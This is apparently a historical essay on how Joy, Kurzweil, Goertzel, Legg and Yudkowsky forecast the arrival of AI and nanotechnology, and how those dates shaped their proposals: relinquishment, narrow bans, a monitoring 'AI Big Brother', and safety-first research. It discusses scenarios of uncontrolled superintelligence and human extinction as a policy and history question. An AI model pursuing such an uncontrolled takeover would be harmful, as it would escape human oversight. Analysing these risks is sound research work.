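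Joy had designed microprocessors and had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010. In 1999 a physicist friend, Brosl Hasslacher, told him that engineers could now make circuits out of single molecules. Joy concluded that computers could keep improving at the same rate for another thirty years, and that by 2030 people could mass-produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings, or one every 18 months. He thought this much computing power would be enough "to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec".

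Joy didn't give a figure for the brain, but Moravec's numbers allow a rough check. Moravec put the power available to a typical AI program in 1998 at 500 million instructions per second. A million times that is 5 × 10^14, which is five times Moravec's estimate for the brain and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. On Kurzweil's estimate, Joy's machines would need a little over four more doublings, or six and a half years, to match the brain.

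Joy said little about where the software would come from. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine. He still feared that people would build one, and build it badly, because in his experience they overestimate their ability to design things. He did not conclude that AI would come much later than the hardware.

AI was only part of what frightened Joy. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, such as engineered germs or tiny machines, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The new technologies might also let a small group cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large facilities that nuclear weapons had required. He thought the breakthrough needed for Drexler's nanotechnology was likely within twenty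 years, or by about 2020. The same news about molecular circuits had changed his mind about both computers and nanotechnology. Without AI, his essay would have kept most of its case for stopping, and its deadline would have been earlier than 2030.

### Relinquishment

Joy considered two other ways to protect people. Some had proposed settling space as quickly as possible, but that would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the danger with them. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines that would work like an immune system for the whole living world. Joy thought such a shield might attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He also doubted that anyone could build adequate shields in time, which is one of the few points where his argument depends directly on the dates.

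Joy thought the only realistic choice left was relinquishment, which he wanted to achieve by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had realised that such weapons would take enormous effort to invent but be easy for others to copy, so it stopped without waiting for other countries. International treaties banned biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993.

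Joy thought governments would need inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary businesses and watch computer networks as well as laboratories. Firms would resist revealing their secrets, and people would object to losing their privacy. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong ethical code, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even if doing so ended their careers.

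Joy acknowledged most of these difficulties, but his main example was weaker than he made it sound. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The treaty also covered weapons that hardly anyone wanted to buy, whereas an intelligent machine would be very valuable to its owner, and its early versions would look like any other useful software.

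Joy didn't say exactly what people should give up. Garreau (2000), in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* in the *Washington Post*, asked how he would personally stop this progress. Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator, and added, "We are tool builders. I'm trailing off here." In his essay, Joy wrote that he was still working to make software more reliable, though he could imagine a day when he would feel morally obliged to stop.

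### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that the dangers were real. He recalled a Nobel Prize winner who told a panel that nobody would see self-copying nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil replied that this might be right at the present rate of progress, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a century's worth would take only 25 years. Doubling every ten years actually makes it 30, but he was also assuming that the doublings would come faster. More fundamentally, no one has a unit for progress in general, so neither the hundred years nor the 25 has a definite meaning.

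Joy quoted Kurzweil as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", with the warning that people had always accused him of optimism. Those odds are compatible with an extinction risk of more than 40 percent. Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk was at least 30 percent. Joy and Kurzweil disagreed mainly about what to do.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that nobody could give up a field as broad as nanotechnology, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every industry and thousands of projects with different aims were contributing to it. He also argued that a ban would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

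But Kurzweil accepted relinquishment "at the right level", which he called fine-grained. His examples came from nanotechnologists themselves. Drexler's Foresight Institute had a guideline that they should not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid self-copying machines to carry their own instructions, so the machines would have to get them from a secure central server, which could refuse to supply any more. He also wanted regulators, defensive technologies and more police surveillance. In his letter to *Wired*, he said that narrow bans wouldn't solve the problem by themselves but would allow more time to develop defences.

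These rules are much easier to state and enforce than Joy's. An inspector can find out whether a machine contains its own blueprint, and most research could continue. But they offer no protection against people who ignore them, such as terrorists. Kurzweil replied that people had once feared computer viruses would destroy networks, yet defences had kept pace and the damage was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit. He thought people would respond far more vigorously to something deadly. That may be true, but the defenders of computer networks learned from thousands of successful attacks, which would be impossible if a single attack killed everyone.

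None of the rules in *Promise and Peril* applies to AI. Kurzweil named superintelligent robots as the third danger, after diseases and nanomachines, but proposed nothing specific that their builders should give up. Inspectors can look for a nanomachine's blueprint, whereas a similar rule for AI would have required him to say which abilities or methods made an AI too dangerous. Hibbard attempted this three years later with his limit on computing power.

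### The reaction on the Extropians list

Most of the Extropians who wrote about Joy were scornful. John Clark called the essay "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was surprised only that Joy had written it. In *Bill Joy*, Fehlinger (2000) objected more to Joy's self-importance than to his fear. Joy had compared his warning to Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and Fehlinger suspected that Joy had only just discovered ideas the list had discussed for years. But Ken Clements, who had read the essay, expected it to be a turning point.

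Another member thought many on the list would disagree with Joy about what counted as the end of humanity. Extropians didn't want grey goo or a plague to kill everyone, but they accepted that people might change greatly over the next century and perhaps stop being biological. Some agreed with Moravec that it would be no tragedy for AIs to replace humans, so they had no reason to support a treaty against AI, whatever date was predicted for its arrival. The member suggested that opposition to being replaced might be "mindless genetic programming".

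In May, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000) announced a public campaign against Joy's essay, with Kurzweil among its supporters. More argued that relinquishment would shift power into dangerous hands and called it unethical, "an unforgivable lassitude and complicity in the face of entropy and death". His full reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring earlier work on the subject. This was a little unfair, since Joy discussed Drexler, Moravec and Kurzweil at length.

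*Wired* printed responses from 85 readers in July, and the list member who described them in *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000) was disappointed to find most of them favourable to Joy. In his letter, Vinge approved of Kurzweil's idea of different levels of relinquishment, but warned against any kind that would require forbidden technology to enforce.

In February 2001 Yudkowsky told the list that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" and that only the remedies were unworkable. Two months later Eugene Leitl, who had disputed Yudkowsky's doubling time in 1996, took Joy's side. Leitl disliked the word "relinquishment", but he wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready", and thought that even a small chance of catastrophe was enough reason to wait.

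Yudkowsky answered Joy with the argument he used in *Creating Friendly AI*, that people who can't accept any risk may face a larger one. He thought Joy was making this mistake, because relinquishment would almost certainly leave rogue groups to develop the technology in secret.

That may describe Joy, but it doesn't answer Leitl, who had asked for a delay without promising complete safety. Yudkowsky had explained in detail why slowing down would increase the risk, and he demanded that Leitl explain in equal detail why it would reduce it. Bostrom had already given Yudkowsky one explanation in 1998, when he said that an extra year or two would let people work on the AI's goals.

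### Similar dates, opposite policies

By 2001 three people who took the danger of extinction seriously had proposed three different policies:

| | Nanotechnology | Human-level AI | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | By about 2020 | Possible by 2030 | Stop the dangerous research by treaty |
| Kurzweil | Probably after 2020 | 2029 | Continue, with narrow bans and better defences |
| Yudkowsky | 2010 or earlier | Target of 2005 to 2010 | Build a safe AI first |

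Joy's and Kurzweil's dates for AI were only a year apart, so the dates can't explain why Joy wanted to stop and Kurzweil wanted to continue. They could have had the same argument even if both had expected AI in 2130. They disagreed about whether a broad ban would stop the research or only hide it, and about whether defences could keep up with weapons. Kurzweil also placed more value on what the technology would provide, while Joy doubted that near-immortality was worth the risk.

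The dates help explain why Joy and Yudkowsky disagreed. Joy expected nanotechnology in twenty years and intelligent robots in thirty, which might be long enough to negotiate a treaty and train inspectors. He complained that scientists had started the Pugwash meetings on nuclear arms control about 15 years too late, and he wanted to start earlier this time. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology within ten years, so another 15-year delay would have lasted past its arrival.

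## Dates in Ben Goertzel's and Shane Legg's plans to build AI

Ben Goertzel, who had told Yudkowsky and Hibbard in 2003 that they were arguing about different futures, was trying to build a human-level AI. *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) explains why the date matters. It uses "Transcension" for any technological change that transforms the nature of life and mind, however slowly, and "Singularity" for the kind that arrives through accelerating progress. Goertzel thought that most of the ethical questions were the same for both, but that people needed to start worrying about them quickly if the Singularity was near, and not yet if the Transcension was 10,000 years away.

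His own urgency came from comparing AI with other technologies. He wanted researchers to study AI "reasonably fast" because he expected serious trouble if people, with their erratic and often self-destructive goals, got nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first. This is Yudkowsky's argument about a race between AI and nanotechnology, with biotechnology added.

Goertzel also suspected that either rival technology would lead to powerful AI before it could start a Singularity by itself. Nanotechnology would provide enormously fast hardware, and biology would provide a detailed understanding of the brain. As with Yudkowsky's brute-force fallback, this would shorten the dangerous period between the rival technology and AI. Some danger would remain, because Goertzel thought destroying all life on Earth might become so easy that somebody would do it.

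### Ten years, with a condition

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Ten years was his estimate of how long it would take to reach a positive Singularity if people made a serious effort, not a forecast of when it would happen or a target he had set for a team. The estimate therefore didn't imply a calendar year until the effort began. Moravec's 1974 estimate also depended on people making an effort, but he specified its size.

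The New Atlantis (2009) reported that at that year's Singularity Summit, Goertzel recalled the earlier talk and said he had just seven years left. He may have been joking, but the countdown doesn't follow from the original claim. If the ten years begin when people really try, and they hadn't yet tried, about ten years still remained in 2009.

The claim also assumes that effort was the main thing missing. Goertzel helped test this with a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of mental tasks. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave even odds that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2040. When respondents imagined $100 billion of extra funding (or $1 billion, since some copies had a typo), their dates moved by only a few years. A ten-year project starting in 2009 would have had to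 succeed about two decades before the median date of 2040.

Twenty-one people is a very small sample, and money is only one kind of effort. But these researchers might have spent the money themselves, so they had a strong incentive to say it would help.

Goertzel kept his view, and Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that he thinks AGI could exist by now if people had tried. Such a claim is very hard to refute, because its author can always say that the effort was too small or used the wrong methods.

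### Experiments before theory

Yudkowsky wanted to know how to make a self-improving AI keep humane values before anyone built one. Goertzel thought this was the wrong order. Nobody knew how an AI's goals would change as it repeatedly rewrote itself, and he thought people could seriously investigate the question only by experimenting on fairly intelligent, self-modifying programs.

Goertzel also doubted that Yudkowsky's goal was achievable. He suspected that human values, a messy network of habits and compromises, would not survive repeated rewriting. He did not expect a specific rule such as "Don't kill humans" to last either. He thought an abstract principle had a better chance, and proposed maximising happiness, growth and choice. He admitted that this was intuition and hoped early AIs would show whether it was right.

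Goertzel planned to do the experiments quickly, present the results to the public, and then choose between two policies. If self-improving AI looked too dangerous, people should build what he called an "AI Big Brother", a system somewhat smarter than humans but designed not to change, which would watch for anyone developing technology that could destroy the world. If the danger looked acceptable compared with other dangers, people should build AGI as fast as possible and teach it ethics.

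The plan requires AIs that are advanced enough to reveal how a superintelligence would behave but too weak to do serious harm. Such AIs might exist for years if progress is gradual. If an AI can go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, as Yudkowsky thought likely, the experimenters might not learn what they need in time.

Goertzel's plan also needed time for public education. He didn't want one person or a tiny team to decide for everybody, and he hoped that education would persuade most people to accept the risk. That could easily take longer than ten years. Unlike Yudkowsky, he wanted both public consent and a quick result.

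Goertzel told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he started working on AI mostly out of curiosity, and that over his career he came to feel that humanity might meet "an unpleasant end" without beneficial AGI soon. This is a later recollection, but the 2004 essay shows that he already had this fear by that year.

### Legg's curve

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, had worked with Goertzel and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him for a book. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg says they later found that someone had used the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security. The paper was by Mark Gubrud, whose work on the subject Yudkowsky had called "halfway sane".

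Since 1999 Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from that December, replaced the single year with a probability distribution. These are the main versions of the forecast:

| When | What Legg was forecasting | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely year 2025, average 2028, 90 percent range 2018 to 2036 |
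| Mid-2011 | Human-level machine intelligence, if no catastrophe intervenes | 10 percent by 2018, 50 percent by 2028, 90 percent by 2050 |
| December 2011 | Human-level AGI | "Unchanged": most likely year 2025, average 2028 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50 percent by 2028 |
| December 2025 | "Minimal AGI" | 50 percent by 2028 |

Legg used a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises fairly steeply and then tails off slowly. The tail is why the average is three years later than the peak. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2010, the peak is 15 years away and the average 18:

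15 = e^(μ − σ²) and 18 = e^(μ + σ²/2)

This gives σ ≈ 0.35 and a median of e^μ ≈ 17 years, so the probability reaches 50 percent around the end of 2026. The shortest period containing 90 percent of the probability runs from 2018 to about 2037, almost exactly the range Legg gave.

Legg's answers in 2011 don't fit this curve. It reaches 90 percent in about 2036, but he gave an interviewer 2050 for that point. The three dates he gave that year fit a much wider curve, which peaks around 2022 and has an average of about 2032. Even so, he said that December that his forecast was unchanged. He was consistent about the middle of his forecast, but he doesn't seem to have had a settled view of how late AGI might arrive.

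### What the computing trend contributed

Legg's 2009 post begins with a graph of the fastest supercomputers of the previous fifty years. He expected the fastest machines to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. The 2020 figure is ten times Bostrom's upper estimate for a brain. Moravec had looked for the year in which computers would match a brain. Legg instead concluded that computing power probably wouldn't be the obstacle any more, and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. Faster machines would help people search for algorithms and let them use less efficient ones.

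The date therefore depended on a guess about algorithms. Neuroscientists told Legg that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards and would understand it within ten years. He thought the cortex was much harder and didn't expect research on it to help AI developers for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a good enough substitute for the cortex within ten years, perhaps from deep belief networks, an early kind of many-layered neural network. Legg's route to human-level AI, unlike Kurzweil's, didn't require scientists to understand most of the brain.

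In the comments Carl Shulman, who worked on AI risk, asked how Legg could be 90 percent confident in such a narrow range when other people with similar knowledge disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and computing trends together. Those he had asked gave dates similar to his, though he admitted they might not be a fair sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT who disagreed strongly. "Let's hope that he's right", Legg replied, adding that he didn't expect cognitive science to be much use for building AGI. Shulman had the stronger argument, because Legg's reason for preferring his own approach didn't justify leaving only a 10 percent chance for everything outside an 18-year range.

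Legg explained his reasoning more fully in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. He said he had formed his views around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, though in earlier posts he dated the prediction to 1999, the year the book came out. The book convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this would make algorithms that could use them increasingly valuable, so people would probably find some. He expected big things to start happening in the 2020s, when researchers would be able to train a program on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime.

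This is a better argument than the one in the 2009 post, because it explains why faster computers would lead people to the right software. But the 2009 post doesn't mention the growth of data, so the argument may be partly based on hindsight.

### The Halloween scenario

On 31 October 2009 Legg ended a talk to about fifty people in London with what he called the Halloween Scenario, which Wood (2009) described in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. By the early 2020s, desktop computers would run 10^15 operations per second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building brain-like AIs. Some would get promising results and be allowed to use supercomputers a thousand times as fast as their own, and a superintelligence might suddenly appear. Legg expected there would still be no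 practical theory of how to make it safe.

The argument depends on the date because it is about whether AI will work before people know how to control it. If AGI were a century away, the theorists might well finish first. Wood thought it reckless simply to hope that AGI would take longer. He also thought it would be very hard to move researchers into safety work, since they worked independently all over the world.

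In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. He gave "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" as the chance that badly designed AI would cause human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg's concern came from AI itself and from how soon he expected it, whereas Yudkowsky in 2000 and Goertzel in 2004 both wanted to build AI quickly partly because they feared other technologies. Legg is therefore a much clearer case of someone whose urgency came from an AI date.

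Like Goertzel, Legg doubted that people could work out safety first. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, because researchers couldn't say much about how to make an AGI safe until they knew how it would work. He also worried that if mainstream researchers became alarmed late, companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race.

### What the date contributed to DeepMind

In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former video game designer, and Mustafa Suleyman. The year before, he had described a somewhat similar organisation on his blog. He thought the Singularity Institute was betting everything on one carefully controlled project to build a provably safe AI, and that this would almost certainly fail. He proposed instead a kind of venture capital company that would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress.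 It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, and once a team started to make serious progress, its priority would be to make that team's design as safe as possible.

The posts and the talk show that Legg already expected AGI in the 2020s, feared it, and wanted safety research done alongside the people building it. They don't show that he founded DeepMind in 2010 because of the forecast. It is reasonable to infer that the date mattered to him, since anyone who expected a dangerous machine within about fifteen years had good reason to join the builders early, but he would have had much the same reason if he had expected it in 2040.

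The date seems to have mattered less to investors. As Hassabis recalls in McDowell (2026), the pitch to them was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, and it didn't include a year. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Singularity Summit, mainly to get one minute with the investor Peter Thiel. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and that Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. A LessWrong review of the same book says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the company was so contrarian. By late 2012 he thought it was too expensive and too mainstream to invest more.

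The community that had grown up around predictions of the Singularity introduced DeepMind to an investor. That introduction is better documented than any influence of the dates 2025 or 2028.

DeepMind's early safety work was modest, given that its co-founder Legg thought AGI had a realistic chance of arriving by 2018. Legg told Patel that DeepMind had always had a safety group, but also that it made its first safety hire in about 2013. That researcher would only work on safety part-time, because he feared that giving up his other research would damage his career. Google agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders may have wanted the board partly because they expected AGI fairly soon, but they sold the company because they were short of money.

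Patel also asked whether DeepMind had done more to advance AI safety or AI's abilities. Legg found it hard to judge, but thought the company had made AI safety more respectable and sped up AI "a bit". If DeepMind did speed up AI, Legg helped make his own forecast come true, much as chip makers did with Moore's law.

### Minimal AGI

Legg now forecasts "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do, such as learning a new job over time and reasoning about what it sees. "Full AGI" would also match the most extraordinary human achievements, such as inventing a new theory in physics. In December 2025 he told Google DeepMind's podcast that he still gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that.

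Legg told the podcast that the 50 percent figure was already on his blog in 2009. But someone who had kept the 2009 curve and learned nothing except that AGI hadn't arrived would have lowered the odds as 2028 approached:

chance before 2028, if still waiting = (chance before 2028 − chance before today) ÷ (1 − chance before today)

The original curve gives a 57 percent chance of AGI before the start of 2028. Given that AGI had not arrived by December 2025, the chance falls to 24 percent, or 35 percent if "by 2028" includes the whole year. To keep saying 50 percent, Legg must have been greatly encouraged by AI's new capabilities. By then his estimate depended little on the supercomputer graph, even though the predicted year had hardly changed.

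In 2009 he also predicted that when human-level AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it. He has since proposed a test that gives them a fair chance to make their case. An AI would first have to match typical human performance on a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands. A team of people would then spend a month or more looking for mental tasks that people can typically do and the AI can't, and the AI would fail if they found even one.

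## What the Singularity Institute did when its target date no longer held

Legg's date of 2028 is still ahead, but the Singularity Institute's target of 2005 to 2010 has passed. By the time it did, the Institute was putting less effort into building a seed AI and more into working out how anyone could build a safe one and warning people of the danger. Yudkowsky still thought the work was urgent, but for different reasons.

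### How the mission changed

In July 2001 the Institute began developing Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's plan. It cancelled the project in 2003, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which also gives the Institute's successive mission statements:

| From | Mission |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop AI that is "safe, stable, and self-modifying" |
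| 2010 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, support a research community, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technologies |
| 2013 | Ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact" |

The 2013 statement puts research, raising awareness and advising other people first, and adds that the Institute may build an AI itself "as necessary".

The change was slow and uneven. In 2005 Yudkowsky still expected a few brilliant programmers at the Institute to build an AI using his new theory. In 2007 the Institute made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it helped him start OpenCog, his open-source AI project. It was therefore still supporting work on building AI two years before its target range ended.

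Yudkowsky was mostly writing about how to think. In April 2003 he told the SL4 list that the Institute needed bright programmers, and that he planned a book on rationality to attract them. The book became a long series of blog posts. He finished them in April 2009, though the project he wanted the programmers for was supposed to finish in 2008.

The clearest break came at the end of 2012. In November the Institute held its first workshop on logic and probability, in December it sold the Singularity Summit to another organisation, and in January 2013 it dropped "Singularity" from its name. For the next several years it concentrated on mathematical research. It later took up politics as well. In 2023 Yudkowsky campaigned publicly for a halt to advanced AI, and in 2024 the Institute set up a team to work on AI governance, which would have counted as meddling under its 2000 plan.

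### Two reasons to abandon the plan

Nanotechnology hadn't arrived by 2010, but by then Yudkowsky already believed that a hastily built AI would kill everyone. Either would have undermined the original plan.

In the autobiographical essay *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) described growing up with the belief that scientists and engineers improved the world while timid people held them back. In 1997 or 1998, he joined an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. When some of his fellow enthusiasts talked about unassailable walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear bomb. During the argument, he noticed for the first time that humanity might die out. He decided that people had to develop AI as fast as possible, to have it before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to do that, but now he had a different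 reason.

He wrote this recollection ten years later, in an essay meant to teach a lesson about changing one's mind, but the record supports it. In his 1996 essay, written before he saw nanotechnology as a threat to the species, he had told readers to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. The nanotechnology threat therefore explains why he chose 2010, but he would probably have tried to build an AI quickly even without it.

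In a later essay in the series, Yudkowsky described what changed his mind about AI. In late 2002 he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realised that, as far as the design made sense at all, it would have been fatal. He had since written about Friendly AI and made safety part of the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, but he hadn't really believed that he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen but doesn't wear a seat belt.

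He concluded that he had to stop and say he wasn't ready to write code. He thought this was very hard to say in his field, where people respected a working program or at least a project that would start as soon as it had money. He also gave up an argument he had once used, that careful developers who paused for safety would lose to careless ones, because being the best project available would not help if its AI killed everyone. He thought he should have refused to go ahead until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

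That rule is stricter than the argument requires. Nobody can be certain of safety in advance, and a developer who knew that a careless rival would launch next month might reasonably launch without that certainty. But his new view of the odds was enough to justify stopping, even if he had been right about nanotechnology. Suppose a hurried AI had a 1 percent chance of turning out well, ten more years of research would raise that to 30 percent, and the chance of a nanowar in those ten years was 70 percent. Waiting would still give a 9 percent chance of a good outcome (0.30 × 0.30), nine times the chance from launching at once.

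In 2002 the nanotechnology deadline was still eight years away, so its failure can't have caused this change of mind. It isn't clear when Yudkowsky stopped believing in the deadline.

### What Yudkowsky disavowed

Yudkowsky told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name, and described his writing from 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call". The disclaimer covers the Plan, *Creating Friendly AI* and the dates he gave the Extropians. The cut-off fits his account of late 2002.

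In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel complained that the disavowal doesn't address the right mistakes. He read the autobiographical essays as explaining why Yudkowsky took so long to worry about badly designed AI, but not examining why he expected nanotechnology to kill everyone or thought his small team had a good chance of finishing an AI by 2010. Garfinkel thought this mattered because Yudkowsky was again predicting, with great confidence, that a new technology would soon cause extinction.

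Several people defended Yudkowsky in the comments. One argued that anyone who does original work will have a mixed record, and that counting errors rewards people who never say anything bold. Garfinkel answered that thinking originally and giving reliable probabilities are different abilities. He also rejected a comparison between the nanotechnology forecast and a bad school essay, because teenagers don't usually found an organisation around their school essays and devote years to them.

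Garfinkel seems right about the essays. *Raised in Technophilia* says that Yudkowsky was right to see nanotechnology as a danger, and that his mistake was keeping his old plans afterwards. It doesn't discuss the year. Elsewhere, he explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005 to 2020 so that a Singularity outside the range seemed unlikely. But that explains only the width of the range. He came closer to repudiating the dates when he later argued that nobody can forecast AI at all, which would apply to his own forecasts too.

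### Urgency without a year

*Three Major Singularity Schools*, which Yudkowsky wrote for the Institute's blog in 2007, separated three ideas that people had been mixing together. Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict what happens once greater-than-human minds exist. Yudkowsky placed himself with Good in a third school, which holds that an intelligence able to improve itself will set off a chain reaction.

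He compared the chain reaction to nuclear fission. If each improvement to an AI leads to k further improvements of similar size, the total that follows from the first one is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

When k is 0.9, the series adds up to ten improvements and then stops. When k is above 1, it keeps growing until the AI reaches some physical limit. This argument includes no dates. Someone can believe that k is above 1 without knowing when anybody will build the first AI of this kind, and extending Moore's law to 2045 doesn't help determine k.

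Yudkowsky gave his view of dates most fully to the science writer John Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said that the threshold that matters is when AI software becomes able to improve itself strongly, and that nobody can know whether this is near or far because no one has a graph of progress towards it. He later used much the same reasoning against Moravec's brain-based dates. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky imagined a secret research project on an island, "working to an unknown deadline".

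The unknown deadline is about how long safety research takes. In 2008 Yudkowsky described what he thought he needed before starting an AI. He wanted a precise statement of what it meant for the AI to be Friendly, and a mathematical proof that the AI would be Friendly when it started. He also needed a theory of how it would make decisions about rewriting itself, so that it would keep trying to stay Friendly. Hardly any of this existed. If it takes forty years and AI takes thirty, researchers should have started ten years ago:

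latest safe start = year AI arrives − years of safety research needed

In 2000 Yudkowsky had wanted to build an AI quickly, so that it would be finished before other people built nanotechnology. He now wanted to finish the safety research before other people built an AI, which is a reason for them to build it slowly.

### Waiting for a sign

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued against waiting until AI looks close before starting work on its risks. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent did something about it, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thought people held back because they didn't want to look foolish. A fire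 alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke, but it helps because it makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected that nothing would ever do this for AI, because people could dispute any sign short of the finished machine.

Yudkowsky gave examples of inventors who did not know how close they were. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two of them flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Yudkowsky thought that people who called AI distant were mostly reporting how hard the work felt with their current tools.

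At a conference where famous researchers had agreed that human-level AI was very far off, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers: putting away dishes without breaking them, and scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Within months a program scored about 70 percent on the schemas, up from a previous best of between 50 and 60. In a survey of 352 researchers, the predicted date depended on how the question was worded. Researchers asked when AI could automate every occupation said in 121 years, while those asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people said in 44.

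These examples are good evidence that a confident "not for fifty years" is unreliable. They are weaker evidence that technologies generally arrive sooner than people expect, since Yudkowsky chose cases where experts had been too pessimistic. His own forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 would have been a counterexample, because it was too early. He did acknowledge that people had also said flight was fifty years away when it really was.

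The Institute's early fundraising gave him another reason to distrust waiting. People who planned to donate "next year" had often postponed again when that year came. He expected researchers who put off safety work to keep putting it off too, and suggested that they spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they could think of.

### Does this argument need a date?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on some idea of how far away AI is, even if it doesn't require a specific date. He borrowed one of his examples from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start preparing now. Most people would agree, but the example relies on the thirty-year figure. If the aliens were due in 5,000 years, it would be sensible to leave the problem to later generations.

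Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute from 2011 to 2015, was more explicit about this. His 2013 piece for MIRI, *When Will AI Be Created?*, begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI in one to ten decades, while Aaronson thought "a few thousand years" more reasonable. Muehlhauser wrote that people should get to work if Yudkowsky was right, but worry about other things first if they could be fairly sure Aaronson was right.

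A simple model shows how much the date matters. Suppose safety research takes thirty years, and AI has the same chance of arriving in every year that begins without it. Then

chance that safety research finishes first = 2^(−(years before starting + 30) ÷ median wait for AI)

| Median wait for AI | Start now | Start in ten years | Loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
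| 50 years | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
| 100 years | 81% | 76% | 5 points |
| 2,000 years | 99.0% | 98.6% | 0.3 points |

Moving the date from 20 to 100 years away changes the loss from waiting by only a factor of two. Someone unsure which date in that range is right still has a strong reason to start now, though the reason almost disappears if the date is 2,000 years away. The argument therefore holds despite very large errors in the forecast, whereas the 2010 plan would have made little sense if nanotechnology had been due in 2035.

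Muehlhauser thought people knew enough to rule out the last row. In his view, nobody should be 70 percent confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70 percent confident that it would take more than 100. The second limit leaves at least a 30 percent chance of AI within a century. In the model above, the median is then at most about 190 years away, and waiting ten years would still lower the chance of success by three points.

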